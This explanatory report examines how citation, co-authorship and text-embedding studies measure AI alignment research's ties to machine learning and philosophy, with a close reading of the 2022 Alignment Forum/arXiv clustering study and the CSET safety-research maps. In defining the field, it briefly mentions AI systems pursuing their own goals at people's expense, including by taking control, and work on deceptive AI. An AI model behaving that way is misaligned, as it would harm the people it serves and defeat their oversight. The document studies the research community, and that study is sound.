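# What citation, authorship and text-analysis studies show about AI alignment's ties to machine learning and philosophy

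## The question and the ways of measuring it

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Philosophers and independent writers produced much of the field's early literature, which was about machines that did not yet exist. Many alignment researchers now train and test large neural networks, and they publish at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers. Practitioners disagree about whether alignment is a part of machine learning, a branch of philosophy or a field of its own. Several groups have tried to settle the question by collecting papers and forum posts, sometimes thousands of them, and recording who cites whom, who writes with whom, and which texts resemble each other. Their answers depend heavily on what they counted as alignment and where they looked for it.

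### The fields and where they publish

The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), it was first used by researchers worried about very capable future systems. They meant that such a system does not pursue goals of its own at people's expense, including by taking control. Academic and company researchers then took up the phrase in other senses. Some now mean that a system reliably does the task a person gives it, and others mean that a deployed system does not create or worsen harmful social trends. These aims can conflict. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable, but someone who fears a takeover may object to the same training because it makes the system more competent. The range of meanings also makes papers harder to count, since a search for "alignment"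 will return work on matching captions to images as well as work on deceptive AI systems.

Most of the studies count AI safety research, a wider category than alignment with no agreed boundaries. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) proposed in *What Is AI Safety?* that it should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. They also documented that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) disputes the assumption that alignment is part of safety. It argues that whether a system does what its makers intend is a question about requirements, which engineers keep separate from whether the system is safe. A result about "AI safety" may therefore not hold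 for alignment alone.

AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI. Most of its authors are not philosophers, despite the name. A study that finds a wide gap between AI safety and AI ethics therefore compares two bodies of AI research and does not measure how close alignment is to philosophy.

Mainstream machine learning here means research that appears at three general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and other work by the people who usually publish there. Alignment researchers also submit to these conferences. In addition, they post papers on arXiv, a preprint server without peer review, and write on the Alignment Forum, a curated website that opened in 2018. Its founders preferred a forum to a journal because posts appear immediately and readers' votes can partly replace peer review. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*,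 a question-and-answer page on the forum from about 2021, said that only 50 to 100 people could post without review. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) notes that some alignment work reaches colleagues only through talks, shared notes and private messages. AI ethics has its own conferences, chiefly FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), while philosophers publish mostly in philosophy journals.

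Some work fits none of these places well. In *An Alignment Journal*, Riedel and MacKinlay announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal for conceptual and theoretical papers that deserve a stricter check than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine learning conference. These papers are probably the closest to philosophy, and a study confined to conference proceedings is likely to miss them.

### Three claims and what each predicts

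The machine learning claim is that alignment is one more topic within machine learning. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines the field as building systems that behave in line with human intentions and values, and says that the field's problems and methods "closely follow the development of machine learning". If this claim is right, alignment researchers should also write about other machine learning topics, appear at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers and cite the same papers. Citations of machine learning work by alignment researchers would be weak support, since researchers in any applied field cite the makers of their tools. Citations of alignment work by machine learning researchers with no special interest in alignment would be stronger evidence.

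The philosophy claim takes several forms. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad separate the technical problem of making AI systems act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. They observe that the normative problem has had relatively little attention. Another common complaint is that AI companies treat alignment as purely a machine learning problem. One reader who made this complaint, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, guessed that there was a 70% chance the companies are wrong.

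Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives a fuller argument in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay written in his own name. Philosophers work out how concepts such as knowledge or right action apply to unusual cases. He argues that advanced AI systems will have to do the same with concepts such as honesty and manipulation, in situations unlike any that people have faced and sometimes too complex for people to check. The systems will therefore need both the ability and the inclination to extend those concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith rejects the stronger view that researchers must first settle questions about consciousness or the foundations of ethics.

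If alignment is a branch of philosophy, alignment researchers and philosophers should cite each other. Missing citations would count against that claim about the research community, but not against Carlsmith's argument, which concerns the nature of the problem. A problem can be philosophical even if the people working on it don't read philosophy journals.

According to the separate-field claim, alignment has its own questions, venues and readers. The AI Alignment Forum page describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet share a framework of methods and standards. An alignment researcher questioned this description in a comment on the LessWrong post *Paradigm building from first principles*, saying they had seen it almost exclusively on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, and not in the wider literature on alignment.

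If alignment is a separate field, most of its links should stay inside it, but most research specialties also link mainly to themselves. Computer vision researchers, for example, mainly cite each other, and their work is still considered part of machine learning. To tell whether alignment is a separate field or an ordinary specialty, a study needs to compare it with other machine learning topics of similar size.

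### What each measure records

The oldest account of citation, from the sociologist Robert Merton, is that scientists cite to credit the work they have used. A rival account is that they cite to persuade, to defend themselves and to gain standing. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies and found evidence of both kinds of motive, but found that only a small share of citations marked a real influence. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, cite a survey of 9,380 authors from 15 fields about 17,154 of their own citations. Respondents judged that 54% of these citations had little or no influence on their work.

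Citations also differ in tone. The review by Tahamtan and Bornmann reports that critical remarks made up 3.4% of the passages citing one management article and about 30% of the citing passages in a sample from engineering journals, though the two studies classified passages differently. Bornmann and Leibel also mention a finding that linguists tend to cite work in support, while philosophers engage with it more critically. An alignment paper may therefore cite a philosopher to acknowledge an influence, to disagree or out of courtesy, and a citation count does not distinguish between these reasons.

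Co-authorship is evidence that people worked together, but Katz and Martin (1997), in *What is Research Collaboration?*, concluded that it is only a partial indicator. Ponomariov and Boardman, in *What is co-authorship?*, asked American researchers about their closest collaborators and found that some were people they had never published with. Author lists can also include people who contributed little. *Making visible the invisible through the analysis of acknowledgements in the humanities* (2017) describes these "honorary" authors, as well as "ghost" authors who contributed much and went unnamed. Acknowledgements capture some of what author lists miss, so *The sum of it all* (2016) combines the two.

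Influence does not require collaboration, since a researcher can take a central idea from a book by someone she has never met. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, chose co-authorship over citations as the more direct sign of collaboration, but acknowledged that it does not capture this kind of influence. This limitation is serious for philosophy because philosophers often write alone. A co-authorship network could therefore show almost no tie to philosophy even if every alignment researcher read philosophical work regularly.

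Text similarity detects shared vocabulary, so it can overstate how close two fields are. A philosopher and an engineer who both write about honesty in language models will use many of the same words, though one reasons from imagined cases and the other trains a classifier. It can also understate closeness when two communities use the same method under different names.

The simplest measure is a count of papers by topic, such as the number of safety papers at a conference each year. This shows how large a topic is. Because conferences grow, a topic's share of all papers is usually more informative than the raw count, but neither figure shows whether authors read, cite or work with anyone outside the topic.

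### A network of six authors

In a co-authorship network, the points are authors, and a link joins any two who have published together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe do alignment research, while Dev, Emi and Femi do mainstream machine learning. Within each trio, every pair has written a paper together, which makes six links. Chloe has also written one with Dev, which makes seven.

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here six of the seven links do, or about 86%. Judging whether this shows strong separation requires comparing it with the share expected by chance. Six people form 15 possible pairs. With two groups of three, six of those pairs fall within a group, so links drawn at random would give a homophily of 40% on average. If five of the six people did alignment research, ten of the 15 pairs would fall within a group, and random links would give 67%.

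A null model is a randomised version of the network that supplies this baseline. One kind keeps the links and shuffles the group labels. There are ten ways to split six authors into two trios. The real split has six links within groups, four of the others have three, and the remaining five have two. The average is 2.8 links out of seven, or 40% again. The observed 86% is more than double that. But one split in ten reaches 86%, and researchers usually require a probability below one in twenty before they call a result significant. In a network of several thousand authors, even a slight excess over chance will pass the test, so the size of the excess deserves more attention than its significance.

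Another kind of null model keeps the number of links each author has and redraws who is linked to whom. Swapping the links Ana–Ben and Emi–Femi for Ana–Emi and Ben–Femi leaves everyone with as many co-authors as before, but homophily drops to four in seven, or 57%. Repeating such swaps many times shows how much of the pattern would arise merely because some authors have many co-authors. The choice of baseline may change a finding. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, used a null model of this general type and confirmed that researchers from the larger racial groups tend to co-author within their own group. It did not reproduce earlier reports that men do the same. This may be because of the stricter control or the habits of computer scientists.

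Betweenness centrality measures how often an author lies on the shortest paths between other authors. The five authors other than Chloe form ten pairs. For six of these pairs, the shortest path runs through her, so her score is 0.6. Dev's score is also 0.6, and everyone else's is zero. If either of them left, nothing would connect the two trios.

The same papers can also give different homophily figures depending on how an analyst labels Chloe and treats her links. She has published with both sides, so the analyst might class her as "mixed". Four of the seven links then join authors with the same label, and homophily falls from 86% to 57%. If the analyst also drops every link involving a mixed author, the four remaining links are all within a group, and homophily is 100%.

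For text analysis, suppose that a language model converts each author's latest abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Ana's text is at (1, 9), Ben's at (2, 8), Chloe's at (6, 3), Dev's at (7, 2), Emi's at (8, 1) and Femi's at (8, 3). Chloe's text is 1.4 units from Dev's and 6.4 from Ben's. Clustering automatically groups documents by this kind of closeness or by citation links. A clustering program set to produce two groups would put Ana and Ben in one and Chloe in the other with the machine learning researchers, although two of her three co-authors do alignment research. Neither result is wrong, because text similarity and co-authorship measure different things.

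With some common clustering methods, the analyst sets the number of clusters in advance, and the program returns that number even when the texts vary gradually, without clear divisions. A cluster is therefore poor evidence of a boundary between groups of texts.

### How the corpus decides the answer

Every measure depends on its corpus, the set of documents that meet a study's inclusion rules. Suppose a researcher collects ten alignment papers from machine learning conferences. Together they contain 100 references, 70 to mainstream machine learning and 30 to other alignment work. Only 30% of the references are to alignment work, so alignment looks like part of machine learning. A colleague then adds 20 forum posts with 200 references, 180 to alignment work and 20 to machine learning. Now 210 of the 300 references, or 70%, are to alignment work, and alignment looks like a separate field, even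 though both researchers counted correctly.

Studies usually have sound reasons for choosing which sources to include. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv preprints, partly because many later appear as conference papers and would be counted twice. A corpus of forum posts has the opposite slant, since the forum's members and administrators decide what appears there.

The rules for deciding which papers count as AI safety research can determine in advance whether a study finds links to philosophy. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, wrote its own definition of AI safety research because no accepted one existed. That definition ordinarily leaves out theoretical inquiry into the content of ethics or fairness. A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably qualify, but an argument that utilitarianism is the right theory for developers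 to adopt probably would not. A scarcity of philosophy in the resulting corpus therefore cannot show that safety researchers neglect it.

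## Comparing the texts of the Alignment Forum and arXiv

In early 2022 Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith, Jacques Thibodeau, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gathered as much alignment writing as they could find, including the forum posts that studies of conference papers leave out. They wanted to know whether a program could find alignment's subfields from the texts alone. Their study, *Understanding AI alignment research*, began at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. It describes alignment as of March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT.

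The team compared Alignment Forum posts with alignment papers on arXiv, and those papers with the AI papers they cite. Both comparisons bear on alignment's ties to machine learning, but the team had no separate set of philosophy texts. The study can therefore show that some alignment work is theoretical, but not how closely that work resembles what philosophers write.

### The collection

The whole collection has about 53.5 million words and includes blogs, books, wikis, newsletter summaries and transcripts of talks. Kirchner and colleagues analyzed only the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other: 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers on alignment. They thought leaving out the rest would cause little bias, because writers often repost or announce their blog posts and reports on the forum.

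For comparison, the team also collected 1,679 arXiv papers that the 707 alignment papers cite but that were not on its list of alignment research. It added 1,000 papers from an arXiv search for "quantum" and more than 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a larger discussion site with close ties to the Alignment Forum.

Most forum posts have one author or a handful, while some of the arXiv papers have more than 60. The forum's software explains part of this difference, because not all users could name co-authors on a post until 2019. A co-authorship network of forum writers would therefore look sparse even if they often worked together.

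### From texts to five clusters

The team turned each text into an embedding with SPECTER, a language model that Cohan and colleagues published in 2020. SPECTER takes the title and abstract of a paper and returns 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on scientific papers and the citations between them, so that papers linked by a citation tend to get similar numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

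A program called UMAP then reduced the 768 numbers to two, giving a flat map meant to keep each text near the texts most like it. The team clustered the texts using all 768 numbers rather than the two on the map, as one member explained in the comments on *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), the team's summary of the study on LessWrong.

The team grouped the texts using k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. To choose the number, the team tried several values and plotted how far the texts lay from their centres. This distance shrinks as the number of clusters grows, so analysts look for a bend in the curve, beyond which extra clusters reduce it much less. The team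 settled on five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective; a different number would have produced a different set of alignment subfields.

K-means returns groups without names, so the team chose names for the five clusters by looking at who wrote the most in each, skimming some of the texts and checking which words were common.

| Cluster | Texts | Most frequent authors (number of texts) | Where its texts tend to appear |
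|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29) | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | S. Armstrong (154), S. Garrabrant (95), A. Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20), D. Hendrycks (17), E. Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | S. Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), P. Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |

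Agent alignment concerns systems that act in an environment, which developers usually train by reinforcement learning, or rewarding good outcomes. Tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, and the team's main example was the large language model. Alignment foundations is work on the field's basic concepts and on making them formally precise. Value alignment concerns working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it. AI governance deals with the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.

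SPECTER's input did not include the authors' names, yet the most frequent authors differ between clusters. Kirchner and colleagues took this as a sign that the clusters match real divisions in the field. This is reasonable evidence, but authors also have favourite words, so a program that groups texts by wording will tend to put one person's writing together whatever its subject. The divisions are also not strict, since Stuart Armstrong is among the five most frequent authors in four of the five clusters, with 239 texts across those four.

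A few people wrote much of the foundations cluster. Its three most frequent authors are credited 343 times across its 988 texts, which is about a third of the texts if they seldom wrote together. In tool alignment, the top three are credited 51 times across 593 texts, or less than a tenth. The team also measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone writes equally often and approaches one when a single person writes nearly everything. Foundations had the highest value of the five clusters. Its size reflects how much a few people posted more than how many researchers worked on theory.

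### How far the forum and arXiv differ

Forum posts and arXiv papers tend to lie in different regions of the map, but the regions blend into each other without a clear border. This is evidence against the two sites hosting entirely separate literatures. The real overlap in subject matter is probably greater than the map shows, because differences in style and format should push posts and papers apart even when they discuss the same problem. SPECTER was trained on scientific papers, so informal posts are unlike its training data. A post may open with an anecdote or a reply to someone else's post, where a paper would summarise its findings. The team's LessWrong summary lists formatting differences between posts and papers among the study's remaining biases.

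However, the team saw the gradual transition on a two-dimensional map, and reducing 768 dimensions to two can hide gaps or create them. The team gave no figure for how well the two sources mix. One way to calculate one would be to find each forum post's ten nearest neighbours in all 768 dimensions and count how many are arXiv papers. If source made no difference, an average of about 25% of the neighbours would be arXiv papers, which is their share of the 2,845 texts.

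Of these findings, the division between theory and application matters most for alignment's ties to other fields. Texts on foundations, value alignment and governance tend to appear on the forum, while texts on agent and tool alignment tend to appear on arXiv. Someone who studied only arXiv would see a field of experiments with trained systems, close to machine learning in its subjects, while someone who studied only the forum would see a far more theoretical field. The choice of sources seems to change the answer for real texts, as it did in the invented example of ten papers and 20 posts.

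A discrepancy in the numbers makes it unclear how sharp the division is. The five clusters contain 3,201 texts, 356 more than the 2,138 posts and 707 papers combined, and the methods section doesn't explain the difference. The team analysed a copy of the forum from 21 March 2022 and released a later copy on 4 June. The README file of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022) dates its table of sources to the June release. If the published counts come from June and the clusters from March, some mismatch is expected, but the later copy should contain more posts, not fewer. Duplicates might also explain the difference. One team member said in the LessWrong comments that their list of arXiv papers contained some, but that they removed these when extracting the texts.

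Because the 356 extra texts are unexplained, it is unclear how much applied work the forum had. The two applied clusters, agent alignment and tool alignment, have 1,160 texts together. If there were only 707 arXiv papers, at least 453 of those texts (39%) must be forum posts, and the forum had a good deal of applied work. If all 356 extra texts were also arXiv papers, the minimum drops to 97 (8%), and the two clusters could consist almost entirely of arXiv papers.

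SPECTER's sensitivity to style could also have produced some of the division. Suppose k-means grouped many forum posts together partly because they are informal, and the team then named the group after its most common subject. If that subject was theory, the label would make theory seem to belong on the forum and would hide the applied posts in the same group. Readers could check this by sorting a sample of posts and papers into theoretical and applied work by hand, without knowing where each had appeared. They could also check whether alignment posts lie closer to LessWrong posts on unrelated subjects than to arXiv papers on alignment. If so, style explains much of the division.

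Still, there are reasons to expect theory on the forum. According to the *AI Alignment Forum* page, the site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015, so it probably inherited writers and readers interested in theory. Theoretical papers also fit badly at machine learning conferences, a problem Riedel and MacKinlay gave as a reason for founding a journal, and this would lead people to post theory on the forum instead. The division is therefore likely to be real, but its size is uncertain.

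In their LessWrong summary, the team went further than in the paper, calling foundations research insular and "largely disconnected" from agent and tool alignment. Distance on a map of texts is weak evidence for this, because the map reflects vocabulary, not who reads whom. Citations between posts and papers would better test whether the groups ignore each other, but the team did not count them.

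### Which machine learning papers counted as alignment

Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, the two most frequent authors in the agent alignment cluster, are best known for reinforcement learning and robotics. Their prominence might mean that alignment and machine learning overlap enough to share leading researchers, or that the list of alignment papers included ordinary reinforcement learning research.

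The team described themselves as "very conservative" about adding papers because they wanted few false positives, but they relied partly on lists that other people had made. They started with a collection that Riedel and Deibel (2020) described in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They added papers from two other bibliographies and an alignment newsletter, plus some they found themselves, and removed those they judged not to be about alignment. General machine learning papers may have entered through the newsletter, because an editor may recommend that alignment researchers read a paper that isn't about alignment.

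Riedel and Deibel aimed for nearly complete coverage of formal research produced between 2016 and 2020 by 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, which gave about 360 items. They collected about 570 more less systematically, including blog posts and work from elsewhere. Papers qualified if they were explicitly about the safety of transformative AI, and others could qualify if people working on the subject were unusually likely to want to read them. Riedel and Deibel included this second group because they did not want to penalise researchers at institutions where talk of transformative AI would seem strange.

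That second rule required a judgement about each borderline paper, and a researcher whose own work was in the database disputed several of these judgements. He pointed to two papers from the same year with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included only one, although the other had four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that the included paper had co-authors from the AI company DeepMind. One of the compilers agreed that the database favoured safety organisations, which were its main source of papers. He added the missing work but expected to drop it at the next review because it was too concerned with near-term problems, and said he would drop most of DeepMind's similar papers too. He also said that the database was a side project and that, as a layman, he could not tell which technical papers were notable.

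The same critic raised a problem for any attempt to measure alignment's distance from machine learning. His example was verification, which is research on proving mathematically that a neural network will stay within set limits. Early papers by academics had made verification a busy topic, and the database left some of them out. If academics had paid it little attention and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, had worked on it instead, he thought the database would certainly have included MIRI's papers. The compiler replied that in such cases he would prefer to exclude the MIRI papers too. That would be consistent, but the problem would remain. If a topic stops counting as alignment once mainstream researchers take it up, the papers left on the list will always look separate from machine learning, however many ideas have passed between the two fields.

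The compilers thus tended to exclude borderline work on making image classifiers and other networks robust, which makes it harder to see why the later study includes so much of Levine's work. No published explanation settles this. Stuart Russell, a prominent writer on alignment, is also among the cluster's five most frequent authors, so the cluster is not just stray robotics papers. Most of it would remain without Levine and Abbeel, who together account for between 55 and 89 texts, at most 16% of the cluster. But the same selection may have let in papers by less prolific authors, who would not appear in a list of the top five. Since the dataset is public, someone could read Levine's 55 papers and count how many discuss human intentions or safety at all.

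### A classifier for alignment papers

Another flaw in the list of arXiv papers was that it showed a steep fall in alignment papers after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Riedel and Deibel had seen a similar pattern in their own data. Formal technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but the total including blog posts and other web content rose from 125 to 161. They considered the pandemic, a move to blog posts and delays in finding new papers, but reached no firm explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their arXiv list was out of date, so they built a classifier to find the papers it had missed.

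The classifier used logistic regression, a standard method, to weight each of the 768 numbers in an embedding and combine them into a score between 0 and 1. The team trained it on 80% of the alignment papers and 80% of the papers they cite, so that alignment papers would score high and cited papers low. They tested it on the remaining 20% of each, roughly 140 alignment papers and 340 cited ones.

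On this test the classifier reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.75. This means that if someone picks one alignment paper and one cited paper at random, the classifier gives the alignment paper the higher score 75% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1.

The AUC is a better guide to alignment's relation to machine learning than the map, because it measures how well the wording of titles and abstracts separates alignment papers from the AI research they cite. An AUC near 0.5 would have supported the view that alignment is just another part of that research, at least in its language, while one near 1 would have suggested a distinct literature. The result is halfway between the two, but several features of the test could have lowered it. The cited papers are the ones most similar to alignment papers in the rest of AI research, so they are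 harder to tell apart from alignment than a random sample of machine learning papers would be. A cautious list of alignment papers also leaves out some that belong on it, and these are wrongly placed in the comparison group when other alignment papers cite them. If the list did include general reinforcement learning papers, they would also make the two groups harder to separate.

The team also did not report a comparable figure for an ordinary specialty such as computer vision, so the 0.75 alone is not enough to tell whether alignment is unusually distinct.

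The team then tried the classifier on the papers from the "quantum" search, and it reliably rejected them. This was an easy test because physics papers share little vocabulary with either group of AI papers, so a program can reject them without being able to distinguish alignment from machine learning. Harder tests would have been machine learning conference papers that no alignment paper cites, and philosophy papers about AI. Accepting the philosophy papers would have been some evidence of the similarity in language that the study otherwise can't measure.

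The classifier also accepted Alignment Forum posts, though it was trained only on arXiv papers. This result is more interesting than the rejection of quantum physics because it suggests that posts and alignment papers have something in common that the cited AI papers lack. It also fits the gradual transition on the map. SPECTER handles posts less reliably than papers, however, so the result is somewhat uncertain.

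To find the missing papers, the team ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section. They kept those that scored above 75%, a cut-off they chose after checking how forum posts scored and reading some of the papers. The score is not a measured probability, so the cut-off does not mean that three out of four selected papers are about alignment. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number in the original list. With these included, the number of alignment papers on arXiv grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

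The team did not report how many of the 4,621 papers are really about alignment, and the proportion could be low. For example, if 100 of 10,000 AI papers concerned alignment, a classifier that found 60 of them but wrongly accepted 5% of the others would select 555 papers, of which 495 would be mistakes. Such errors alone could also produce a rising curve, since a constant error rate adds more papers as arXiv's AI section grows. Because the section is older than the alignment field, nearly all papers selected from its early years must be mistakes, and their number would give a rough measure of how often the classifier wrongly accepts papers.

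When the team redrew their map of the field with the added papers, the original clusters kept to distinct regions, but some of the new papers fell in the gaps between alignment foundations and agent alignment. Theoretical work had therefore looked isolated partly because the original list of papers was short. It's also possible that the new papers came from older AI research on logic and planning, whose authors used similar terms but had no connection with alignment. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the extra papers would have changed the clusters themselves. A team member replied that they hadn't rerun k-means, and that the clusters might look slightly different if they did.

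### Later work with forum posts

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since, although a repeat in a little-read forum post would be easy to miss. The forum posts from 2022 to 2024 that link to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* mostly present search tools and chatbots, survey the software alignment researchers use, or review research agendas. One of these posts, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), is a hand-compiled index that describes existing maps of alignment research as mostly too old to be useful. Kirchner and colleagues had warned that descriptions of such a fast-growing field might become inaccurate soon after publication, and planned regular updates.

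Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, maintain a successor to the 2022 study's dataset. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a newer database of papers, has been using that successor to add posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs. A reader suggested clustering the papers in the database by their embeddings. Once the posts are added, this would come close to repeating the 2022 study.

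Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cited Kirchner and colleagues as evidence that new safety research often appears first in preprints and blog posts, so they added preprints from 35 research groups and individual researchers to their collection. They compared AI safety papers with AI ethics papers, so their study doesn't show whether forum writing has moved closer to machine learning.

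A repeat of the 2022 study would need to reconsider how it separates language models from agents, as well as include newer posts. The 2022 team treated large language models as tools that turn an input into an output, and systems that act in the world as a separate subject within reinforcement learning. Developers now build agents out of language models, so the boundary between these two applied clusters has probably weakened. It is unknown whether theoretical work on the forum has moved closer to either cluster.

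## Maps of safety research drawn from large publication databases

Kirchner and colleagues used lists of alignment papers that other people had compiled, so they relied on those people's judgements about borderline cases. Another approach is to start from a database covering all of science and write a rule that picks out the relevant papers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has tried this in two ways. Two CSET researchers looked for safety topics among groups of papers that cite each other, and CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a model to mark individual articles as safety research. Both efforts count AI safety research, which includes alignment and much else, and compare it with AI research as a whole, but neither compares it with philosophy papers.

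Both rely on a corpus that CSET builds from five sources, including arXiv and the open database OpenAlex. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus, it now has records of more than 280 million scholarly articles. Software removes duplicates and links each article to its authors, their institutions and its citations. None of the five sources is a collection of forum posts, so the corpus probably lacks most of the theoretical writing that Kirchner and colleagues found on the Alignment Forum.

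### Clusters of papers that cite each other

CSET's Map of Science assigns each paper in the corpus to one cluster of papers with many citations between them. The program searches for the grouping that keeps the most citations inside clusters, relative to what would be expected by chance. Papers in the same cluster usually cite some of the same work, which is better evidence of a shared literature than similar wording.

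Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched this map for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research tries to keep AI systems working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback, so programmers don't have to specify it exactly. Reward learning is the closest of the three to alignment because it directly concerns getting a system to pursue what people intend.

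The researchers took keywords from three overviews of safety research and found 42 clusters of papers in which at least 5% contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those on subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each remaining cluster and kept the clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

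| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers in each cluster (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |
| AI risks and futures (not among the eight) | 1 | 1,268 | 41% |

Robustness was the largest and most coherent area. Its biggest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a photo changed imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels it. The choice of keywords may have contributed to this focus. Toner and Acharya searched for "adversarial example" but left out "distributional shift", the problem of a system's inputs differing from its training data, because researchers use that term in many areas of machine learning.

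Their method is therefore best at finding safety topics that have formed their own clusters, and most likely to miss work that is thoroughly mixed into machine learning. Toner and Acharya acknowledged, for example, that some reward learning papers might have gone uncounted because they sit in a cluster mainly about deep reinforcement learning.

Reward learning made up 27% of the papers in the eight clusters, and all three of its clusters belonged to research on human-robot interaction. Toner and Acharya found it a "more awkward fit" with AI safety than robustness or interpretability, because much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They were especially unsure about work on robots that learn by copying a demonstration, but decided to include it. The brief also gives inconsistent estimates of relevance for two of the clusters, 81%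 and 62% in the main text but 56% and 59% in an appendix. About 72% of the reward learning papers were relevant by the main text's figures, or 63% by the appendix's, compared with 92% for robustness and 84% for interpretability.

Toner and Acharya did not report how often the eight clusters cite each other, so their study can't show how closely reward learning is connected to the other areas. It does show that reward learning shares a literature with robotics. The three most cited works in the reward learning clusters were a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration and two early papers on inferring a goal from behaviour, one by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng and the other by Ng and Stuart Russell. Abbeel and Russell were also among the most frequent authors in the agent alignment cluster that Kirchner and colleagues found by comparing texts. Abbeel's prominence there may therefore reflect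 a real overlap between alignment and robotics, although the list could have included some of his unrelated papers.

Philosophical work on AI risk was mostly in another cluster, which Toner and Acharya noticed by chance. They described it as a "grab bag" of writing on superintelligence, the future of AI and related subjects, with some technical safety research. Its most cited works included *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by AI researchers that turned worries about future systems into problems that researchers could study with experiments. The presence of both works in one cluster is some evidence that technical safety research and philosophy share a literature. But the cluster also contained popular books by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, so many of its papers may have been neither technical nor philosophical.

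This cluster, which had the most philosophy, was not among the eight because fewer than half of its papers were about AI by CSET's measure. The rule that excluded it was meant to keep the search within AI. The cluster's 41% relevance would have narrowly passed the final test.

The eight clusters held about 0.8% of the papers in clusters where most papers were about AI. Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research, but they searched for only three kinds of safety work. Their clusters also come from a version of the map that CSET replaced in August 2021, before developers widely used human feedback to train chatbots. Reward learning papers would probably be less concentrated in robotics today.

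Repeating the analysis with the current map would not give directly comparable results. ETO's *Documentation* of the clusters says that since December 2025 CSET has grouped papers using both citations and the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Alignment papers and philosophy papers that use the same words could now share a cluster even if they rarely cite each other.

### How ETO decides what counts as safety

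ETO's classifier labels each article individually, so it can find safety research inside clusters that are mainly about something else. ETO defines AI safety research as work aimed directly at making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition, which ETO calls "broad by design", ordinarily includes alignment with human values and intentions, robustness, explainability, bias, testing, monitoring, training for users and developers, and systems that coordinate with people. It excludes general improvements in accuracy and most research on protecting privacy.

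The definition is much narrower for conceptual work. It ordinarily excludes research agendas as well as theoretical inquiry into ethics, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future research are less likely to qualify. It also excludes research on indirect effects, such as whether AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. Much of the alignment foundations cluster in the study by Kirchner and colleagues would probably not qualify even if it had appeared in journals. On a strict reading, even "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might be excluded as a research agenda.

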